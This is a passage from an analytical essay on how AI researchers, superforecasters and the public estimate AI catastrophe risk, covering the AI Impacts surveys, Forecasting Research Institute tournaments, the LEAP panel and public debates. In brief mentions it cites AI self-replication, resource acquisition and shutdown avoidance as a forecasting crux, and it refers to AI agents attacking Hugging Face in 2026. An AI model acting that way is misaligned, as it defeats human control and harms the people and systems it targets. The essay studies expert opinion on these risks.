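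Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, didn't trust this sample, partly because it included people who had attended a philosophy conference in Greece. He asked the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when they thought superintelligence would arrive. The association gives the title of fellow to distinguished researchers. About 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, and 92.5% chose "more than 25 years" or "never". Etzioni reported this in MIT Technology Review in September 2016, with the headline claim that the experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

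Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be a threat. A fellow who expected it in forty years could still consider it the most dangerous invention in history. They also objected that he had treated "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable future. Most of the 92.5% had chosen that answer, and only a quarter of all the fellows who replied had said "never".

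Etzioni had a fair point about who should be surveyed. His respondents were more eminent than Müller and Bostrom's, and about four in ten of the fellows replied, a much higher rate than AI Impacts has had since. But their answers don't support his headline, and they don't conflict much with the poll he was attacking. If HLMI arrives between 2040 and 2050 and superintelligence follows within thirty years, superintelligence will probably arrive more than 25 years after 2016, as most of the fellows said.

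### Other questions and other people

In 2025 Cian O'Donovan of University College London and his colleagues published a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. In response to an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as the main one, according to Portfolio. A journalist can therefore cite a large survey to claim either that half of AI researchers see a serious chance of catastrophe or that hardly any of them worry about it.

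People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, which is likely to be something they have seen happen. When they are asked for the probability of a specific outcome, they give a number even if they hadn't thought about that outcome for months. So someone could honestly name misinformation as a main concern and also give a 10% chance of human extinction or disempowerment.

The AI Impacts respondents did something similar. In the 2024 round they said how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years:

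- 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes
- 77% about the manipulation of public opinion on a large scale
- between 69% and 72% about dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian control of populations, and growing inequality
- 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals

The survey that produced the alarming median also found that more researchers were concerned about misuse and politics than about a rogue machine. O'Donovan's 3% is good evidence of what concerns researchers most. We can infer little from it about how probable they think a catastrophe is, because a person who ranks concerns by likelihood will put misinformation above extinction at almost any p(doom).

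*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, asks experts who would be exposed to a risk, how badly it would hurt them, and who is responsible for dealing with it. It divides responsibility into whether someone ought to act, whether they have the skills and resources to act, and how far they are causing the harm. The answers could help a government decide whom to regulate. They can't be compared with a p(doom), because an expert might consider a risk remote and still hold developers fully responsible for it.

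Who is surveyed affects the results as much as which question they are asked. The four groups in this table answered nearly the same question about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

| Who answered | Difference in the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, October 2023 | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | None | 10% | 18.3% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Only counts outcomes before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
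| Audience at a public event at Harvard | Adds a remark about "unimpeded" development | Between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |

The 59 leaders were due to attend an invitation-only meeting on existential risk and had agreed to share their answers. Their question covered only the period before a set date, which should have made their estimates lower than the researchers', but their estimates were still much higher. Selection could explain the gap, since people who think AI is safe rarely choose to work on AI safety.

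The Harvard audience gave the highest figures, although its members were not a sample of experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to self-selection, since people who attend an event about extinction are probably already worried about it. It also cites the time that had passed since 2023 and the use of the word "unimpeded". Anyone who thinks governments may step in should give a higher probability when assuming they won't.

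A single headline about "experts" would hide the tenfold difference between these groups' figures. The published researchers' figure is the best guide to what the field as a whole thinks, because they are the only group in the table that the organisers chose without regard to interest in the subject.

### How wording changes the answers

The 2024 respondents gave an even chance that HLMI, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would arrive by 2042. AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their answer was 2098. The two dates ought to be close together, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that could do every task could also do every job. AI Impacts says it doesn't know exactly why they are 56 years apart, though the different definitions and ways of asking probably contribute.

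The gap may arise because respondents asked about "every task" think of desk work, while those asked about "all occupations" think of nurses and plumbers. Some may also estimate when employers and customers would let machines do a job, rather than when machines could do it. Whatever the cause, politicians can quote 2042 to argue for urgency or 2098 to argue for calm, both from the same survey.

AI Impacts deals with this by asking both questions in every round and publishing both answers. Both have moved in the same direction, though that doesn't show which date to believe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper by Grace and her colleagues on the 2023 round, put the date for all occupations at 2116, compared with 2164 a year earlier. That date has since moved another 18 years earlier. The trend towards earlier dates is much firmer evidence than any single date.

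The answers about catastrophe look steadier, with medians of 5% or 10% in every version, but they are also inconsistent. In 2022 and 2023, the median was 10% for the version about people's inability to control AI and 5% for the general version. The general version includes every way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, including loss of control, so its median should be at least as high. Different people answered the two versions in each round, so no individual contradicted himself. But mentioning loss of control apparently made catastrophe easier to imagine, and so made it seem more likely. Psychologists have found the same mistake in many other settings and call it the conjunction fallacy.

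Ezra Karger and colleagues found a larger effect in a 2023 study. They first told some participants about rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. Perhaps many people who write 5% mean only "unlikely", and would write a far smaller number if the question format made that easy.

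Grace doubts that respondents who gave figures like 5% really meant something close to zero. Someone whose real estimate was one in a million would naturally write 0% or 1%, and she can't see why they would write 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 25% or 50%, which can't all be misstatements of a near-zero estimate. As far as she knew, nobody else had found an effect of that size. And researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents, though more thought should have lowered the figures if they were just mistakes.

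These are good replies to the suggestion that the researchers' true median is one in a million, but weaker replies to the idea that many respondents had no settled probability before they saw the form. Mentioning lightning strikes and asking for "1 in X" may push estimates down, just as asking for percentages pushes them up. This is another reason to read both 5% and 10% as "a real possibility" and not to base a calculation on the difference.

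In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the 2023 round more broadly. He found that respondents' probabilities for what AI would be doing by 2043 were "not even close" to consistent with each other. This is partly a result of the survey's design, because different people answered different questions, and medians from different groups needn't be as consistent as one person's beliefs should be. He also thought it absurd that respondents gave only a 10% chance of AI being vastly better than people two years after HLMI, since a machine that outperformed people at everything by quite different means would hardly do so by a small margin. That point is debatable, because HLMI only has to be somewhat better and cheaper than people.

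Grace accepts much of this. She writes that the predictions are inconsistent across framings, and that researchers disagree so widely that most of them must be quite inaccurate. She gives two reasons for surveying them anyway. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey refutes that. Governments also have to act on somebody's guess, and she would rather it came from a large number of well-informed people than from whoever is in office. When the 2023 results came out, she told New Scientist that the belief in a "non-minuscule risk" was much more telling than the exact percentage, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*.

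### The researchers who did not answer

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. With about 10% answering, it could be enormous. Let q be the share of non-respondents who would have given a probability of at least 10%. The share among everyone invited is then:

0.10 × 51% + 0.90 × q

The share of all those invited who would say 10% or more could be anywhere from 5%, if no non-respondent would, to 95%, if all of them would. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the non-respondents. Suppose they are half as likely as respondents to give at least 10%, which means 25.5% of them would. The share among all those invited is then 28%, and the headline would change from "half of AI researchers" to "more than a quarter".

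The share would fall below 10% only if non-respondents were less than one-ninth as likely as respondents to give such an answer, which would require a very strong link between people's opinions and their decisions to reply.

Grace's main argument against such a connection is that most people didn't know what the survey was about when they decided whether to take it. The 2023 invitation said the subject was "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risks. People who opened the survey could see three pages before they had to answer anything, and extinction came up only on the third. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, which included the second question about catastrophe. If the subject of catastrophe put sceptics off, more of them should have left when they got to it.

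She also offered $50 for a completed survey and sent repeated reminders, which should bring in people who don't care much about the subject. In 2022 she tried invitations with different logos, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, and saw no consistent difference in how many people replied.

Safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, as Grace says. But in 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the social effects of smarter-than-human machines "a great deal" of thought, and most safety researchers would surely be in that group. Suppose the group made up the same proportion of respondents in 2024 and everyone in it gave at least 10%. Removing them all would lower the pooled share of respondents who gave at least 10% from 51% to about 45%. This small change might pull the median back below 10%, because the median is below 10% when fewer than half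 of respondents give at least 10%.

Her best evidence is that in 2023 the median was still 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought. Enthusiasts can't have produced that figure, since she had left them out. Non-respondents may still disagree with this group, because people who like speculating about the future may be readier both to fill in such a survey and to take extreme outcomes seriously. But such a bias is likely to be milder than one caused by campaigners.

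The known differences between those who answered and those who didn't could bias the results in more than one direction. Women were about two thirds as likely to take part as researchers in general, and they expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to take part, and they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe.

Some people refuse on principle to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined the 2023 round because he thought many of its questions came from the point of view of people who already feared existential risk. Refusals like his remove sceptical answers from the results.

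Grace replies that the survey isn't mainly about extinction, and that half of the respondents answered questions about misinformation and inequality before the subject came up. She has also tried to find out how common such refusals are. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part. Only twelve of many thousands did, and two of them objected to how they expected people to use the results. A very small informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had a reason connected with their opinions. If that were right, if all of them would have put the risk below 10%, and if the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered, the share of everyone invited who would put the risk at 10% or more would fall from 51% to 46%.

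So Dietterich's refusal has little effect on the results unless many others felt the same. His complaint about the questions is harder to dismiss. Asking about extinction several times implies that it is a serious possibility, and this may influence respondents' answers, as the mention of losing control apparently did.

Most of Grace's defence relies on the 2023 survey, in which 15% of the people she contacted took part. The response rate was already declining, from a higher level in 2016 to about 17% in 2022, and it fell to 10% in 2024. An analysis she cites found that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people usually get about that rate, but a normal response rate does not rule out a large bias. It would help to know whether researchers who had given the subject little thought also gave a median answer of 10% in 2024.

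O'Donovan's survey is more exposed to the same problem. Grace notes that only 4% of the people it contacted responded, that its authors chose whom to invite by a method they didn't make transparent, and that they seem to have excluded 20% of the completed answers. She is judging a rival survey, but the low rate alone means that the 3% who named existential risk could stand for anything from 0.1% to 96% of those invited. (On the last point her own survey did no better in 2024, when AI Impacts discarded 23% of the replies, in its case because the people should never have been invited.)

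Other researchers are missing because AI Impacts didn't invite them. It finds people through their publications, and frontier developers publish less at those conferences than they used to. According to the 2024 report, company researchers are probably under-represented for this reason. These researchers know the most about the newest models and have the most money at stake.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could set off explosive growth by improving itself, so a survey with more company researchers would probably report earlier dates. It is less clear that it would report more danger. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of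 AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the concerns they raised most often were concentrated power and secret progress, which are not the same as extinction. In the 2023 survey, industry and university researchers both had medians of at least 5%.

### Where researchers agree

Researchers agree most about safety research. In the 2024 round, 72% wanted more or much more of it. It was easy to say yes, because respondents didn't have to choose what should receive less money in return, and some might have hoped to get the grants. Still, someone who thought the dangers were imaginary would have little reason to want more work on them.

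AI researchers are evenly divided over whether the chance of an extremely bad outcome is at least 10%, and optimism is a poor guide to which side they are on. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to lead to good outcomes than to bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. A smaller, newer survey found a similar mixture. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century, while nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity overall. The largest group, 37.9%, thought the main danger of the next ten years was malicious use of AI.

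The 2024 respondents were split almost evenly on the pace of AI progress. When asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9% in a year.

Cybernews got a different result. Nearly 40% of its respondents wanted to slow work on the most powerful models, another 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily, and a quarter preferred the current pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, writes that more than half favoured "slowing or stopping", apparently about the same survey, although the suspension would be temporary. The events of the summer may have changed people's minds, but Cybernews asked specifically about frontier models, and even a random sample of 103 people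 could be wrong by ten percentage points either way. The researchers who agreed to answer a month after Coxon's resignation may also have been unusually worried. AI Impacts would have to repeat its question to show whether opinion has shifted.

In 2025, AAAI asked researchers whether scaling, which means building larger versions of current systems with more data and computing power, would be enough to reach AGI. The Decoder reports that 475 people took part, two thirds of them academics and just over half from North America, alongside a panel of 24 experienced researchers. Of those who answered, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, which is close to LeCun's view of language models.

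Opinion looked less settled by October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% of the Cybernews respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so they don't establish a fall from AAAI's 76%, but AAAI's respondents answered before most of the progress of the past eighteen months.

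Doubts about scaling offer little reassurance, because some people who hold them still expect AGI soon. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of respondents thought that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five years, for a total of 66%. Since 52.4% said that AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 18% must have thought both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI already exists or will within five years.

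Respondents to that survey also disagreed widely about timing. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as a well-trained person. A fifth of respondents said AGI already existed, and 3.9% said nobody could ever build it.

The table ranks five claims from the most agreement to the least. The ranking is approximate, because the surveys used different questions and samples.

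| Claim | How researchers answered | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research deserves a higher priority | 72% want more or much more (AI Impacts, 2024) | Broad |
| Scaling up current methods won't be enough for AGI | 76% think success unlikely or very unlikely (AAAI, 2025); 52% say AGI needs a breakthrough (Cybernews, 2026) | A majority, perhaps a shrinking one |
| The chance of extinction or similar disempowerment is at least 10% | 51% (AI Impacts, 2024); over 40% for a "catastrophe" this century (Cybernews, 2026) | An even split |
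| Development should slow down | 34% prefer slower and 34% faster (AI Impacts, 2024); about 55% would slow or suspend frontier work (Cybernews, 2026) | Divided, possibly moving towards yes |
| Machines will match people at all work by the middle of the century | Even chance by 2042 for every task, but only by 2098 for every occupation (AI Impacts, 2024) | Very little, and it depends on the wording |

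## What forecasting panels show, and why argument rarely settles the matter

The researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey gave each probability once, without seeing anyone else's answer. In a forecasting tournament, participants write down their reasons, read other people's, revise their numbers, and receive a score once the answer is known. If people disagree about AI danger mainly because they answered in a hurry or hadn't heard the opposing arguments, a tournament should bring their estimates closer together.

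### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to its post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants were experts who worked on AI or on other threats to humanity, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and superforecasters, who were generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. They forecast alone at first and later in teams that mixed the two groups, with rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that persuaded others.

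Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that this design would combine the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill with probabilities into good predictions. But the two groups stayed far apart on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was much wider for AI.

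Some readers blamed the participants. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many of them had barely encountered the argument for extinction risk before, and couldn't absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing other questions. Others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The tournament's report gives this some support, since 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

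### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tested both suspicions in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned people, mostly AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom it expected to say more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned group.

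Participants estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The project defined this unusually narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, to fewer than a million people or an economy of less than $1 trillion a year. A world in which machines ruled over billions of comfortable people wouldn't count, although Carlsmith would call such a permanent loss of power a catastrophe if it was bad enough. So the project's figures aren't directly comparable with the 10% from AI Impacts.

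The sceptics read a series of essays on the subject by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each sceptic had a video call with a concerned participant, usually with a moderator present. The two had to summarise each other's views before they looked for cruxes together. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of the best into questions that everyone answered in about ten minutes each, and chose four for an hour's work. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

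| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, lowest to highest | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, lowest to highest | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small movement on the concerned side owed little to the sceptics. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. (By the end, the most worried sceptic and the least worried of the concerned gave nearly the same figure, so the medians make the two camps look more separate than they were.)

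Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's version of its opponents' case mostly matched the opponents' own. The sceptics mainly argued that many things would have to go wrong within a few decades, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory without real examples deserves little weight. The concerned answered that nobody knows how to align powerful AI, that companies have reasons to be careless, and that survival also requires many things to go right. Some people on both sides complained that the others had misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. The institute had also picked people who disagreed strongly, and they may be harder to persuade than most.

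### Why the cruxes explained so little

The organisers wanted questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. They ranked the questions by how far the answer would move people on average, allowing for how likely each answer was. A rule of probability limits how large that average can be:

P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if the event happens) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if it doesn't)

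A person's estimate today is therefore the average of the estimates they expect to hold once they know whether an event happened, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. In an example from the report, a worried person starts at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

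A sceptic who starts with a 0.1% estimate of the chance of catastrophe can't consistently expect to become much more worried, whatever question the organisers choose. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of an event that would raise her estimate to 1%. That possibility alone accounts for her whole 0.1% (0.1 × 1%), so she would have to believe that catastrophe is impossible if the event doesn't happen.

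The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. The concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress passed without one. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

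Most of the other strong cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and about AI systems that do harm by seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability were weak cruxes for both groups, although people constantly argue about them in public. One of the most informative questions was whether a person's own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence, though some may just follow their friends.

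The 5% figure covers one question at a time. Nobody asked participants what they would think if several surprising things happened together, which might move them much further. They may also have pictured the same event differently. A worried person who was told that an AI had resisted shutdown might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a program that only technically fit the description.

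The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 resembles the demonstrations the sceptics said would shift their views, but it is weaker evidence about whether an AI can copy itself or avoid shutdown. The institute could learn a lot by asking the same 22 people for new estimates.

### What the two sides still disagreed about

The groups largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed far more about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

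When the organisers extended the period to a thousand years and added outcomes such as a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the medians came much closer, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. So a good part of the disagreement is about when things might go badly wrong. It would be unwise to rely on the thousand-year figures, because most research on this kind of forecasting covers events within two years, and many participants said they had little confidence in their long-range numbers. For this century, the groups stayed far apart even on a less extreme outcome. The concerned gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%.

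Rosenberg and colleagues trace some of the remaining disagreement to beliefs that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. Both observations come from history, and nothing that happens in AI before 2030 will show which is the better guide.

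The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Readers of the institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, disagreed about whether this counts against the group. One said that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to what has happened before. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future more reliable, and that an argument which doesn't persuade people with a good forecasting record probably isn't good enough. The second reader has a point, but those people earned their record on questions that stayed open for about seven months on average, and they had no comparable record on unprecedented technologies.

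Values seem to explain little of the gap. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of most people dying as they would to a 25% chance. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises behind such disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. In the 2023 project, the organisers had fixed the definition of catastrophe, and the two sides assigned almost the same probability to powerful AI being developed. The remaining disagreement was mostly causal, about what such an AI would do and how people would respond.

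Adversarial collaborations in other subjects don't convert many participants either. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists whether theirs had changed anyone's beliefs, about 34% said it had, 24% said it hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scientists often had new experiments to look at. The 22 forecasters had no new data about 2100, only each other's reasons, so it isn't surprising that they changed their views less.

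### Who was more accurate

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology.

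The superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models did far better than participants had predicted on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. The superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts had expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters gave the AI progress that happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%. A language model wrote that summary, so the exact figures need checking, but they agree with the institute's own account.

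The forecasters' accuracy does little to show which risk estimate to trust. The two groups did equally well across all 38 questions, yet the AI experts had put the probability of extinction from AI eight times higher than the superforecasters. On the AI questions alone, the experts came closer. This is a weak reason to move towards their estimate, because even they gave the actual outcomes low probabilities, and forecasting a test score is quite different from forecasting whether an AI will act against its makers. The comparisons are also between groups, so they don't show whether the most accurate people within each group were the most worried or the least.

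The superforecasters' mistake about timing may also matter less than it seems for their view of danger. In the 2023 project, the sceptics already expected powerful AI this century and still thought catastrophe very unlikely. Correcting their dates by ten years would not change most of their reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

### LEAP, the current panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a three-year panel that the institute started in June 2025. Every month the institute surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, and it keeps their forecasts to score later. When the institute introduced the panel, its experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who worked on AI policy. The panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry members worked for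 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel reaches some of the company staff whom surveys of published researchers tend to miss.

Individual experts disagreed widely in the institute's first three rounds, but their professions didn't explain why. The institute compared the professional groups in 408 ways and found a statistically significant difference in 32, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. It found little sign that economists doubt AI will change much or that company staff expect extraordinary results, though the two groups have those reputations.

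The panel's ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered the dangers of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event by the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public said 35%. The threshold for deaths is low, since one plane crash caused by faulty AI software would pass it. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

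Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, had a 25% chance of happening by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the experts' median 62% probability that it happens gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Amodei's worry that a swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within a year implies a much shorter timeline, but the panel answered a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

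In the same round, the experts also answered a question about an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The institute published their answers for slow and rapid progress. Insider.gr, a Greek news site relaying a Bloomberg article, gives their answers without any assumption about progress.

| Median chance that AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
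|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow up to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid up to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed, much like those who dispute Carlsmith's warning shots, about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert thought AI would account for about two thirds of the risk of a catastrophe that large this century if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

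The superforecasters were about half as worried as the experts about mass death, but more pessimistic about a serious accident, so they evidently don't think AI is harmless. They also don't seem to expect AGI later than the experts do. In the eighth round, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, assuming it comes before 2100. As in the 2023 project, the two groups disagree about how a powerful AI would go from doing damage to killing a large share of humanity.

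The gap between AI experts and superforecasters has narrowed since 2022, when the experts put the chance of a catastrophe of about this size by 2100 at 12% and the superforecasters put it at 2.13%. The superforecasters' figure has hardly changed through four years of rapid progress. The experts' figure has fallen to 5%, but it comes from different experts. The 2022 group included many specialists in existential risk, while LEAP includes dozens of economists and policy researchers. This change in membership could account for the whole fall, so the lower figure isn't evidence that experts have become less worried.

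### A misread figure

For LEAP's first report, the institute asked its panel of experts what percentage of the panel would say in December 2030 that each scenario was the closest match to reality. The report instead presented the answers as the chances of the scenarios themselves. It said the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-winning novels and finish years of research in days or weeks, and a 28% chance of slow progress. Readers soon disputed this result.

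An answer to that question is a predicted share of votes. A forecaster who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and that most would choose another one, should answer 23%. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think that candidate is almost sure to be elected. Panel members would also only be choosing the nearest of three descriptions, so their choice wouldn't mean that everything in that description had happened.

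The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the mistake. Nobody on the panel gave a probability for either scenario, so anyone using the later results can't combine the 23% and 28% with the conditional risks in the table to get an overall probability.

### Audiences

Ordinary listeners change their minds more easily than forecasters. At a Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Most of the audience supported the motion in polls before and after the debate, but the sceptics gained a few percentage points and so won under the organisers' rules.

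An audience at Harvard moved the other way in March 2026. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed it for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience themselves for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed questionnaires both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI development goes largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

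| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew only a little about the subject also gained the most confidence in their answers, even though they had heard only about an hour of discussion. The ten self-described experts are too few to support a conclusion, since the 20% of them who lowered their estimates were two people.

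Both audiences had chosen to attend, so neither represents the public. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some listeners may have felt pressure to agree with the talk they had just heard, even in an anonymous poll. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own speech. Nobody polled either audience again months later, so the changes may not have lasted.

These votes are evidence about persuasion, not about the size of the danger. A good speaker can move newcomers ten points in either direction in an evening, because they haven't yet heard the replies. The sceptics in the 2023 project heard the replies for eight weeks, and their median forecast moved by 0.02 percentage points.

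## How much weight many agreeing voices carry

People who want to show that experts agree about AI danger often cite open letters for their famous names and many signatures. But a signer only endorses a text that others wrote, without giving a probability. Organisers also rarely report how many people declined to sign, so a letter can't show what share of a field agrees with it.

### What the letters commit their signers to

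The four best-known letters ask for quite different things. The most recent, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies by 29 July.

| Letter | What the signers asked for or asserted | What they could sign without believing |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Developers should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | That AI will probably cause a catastrophe |
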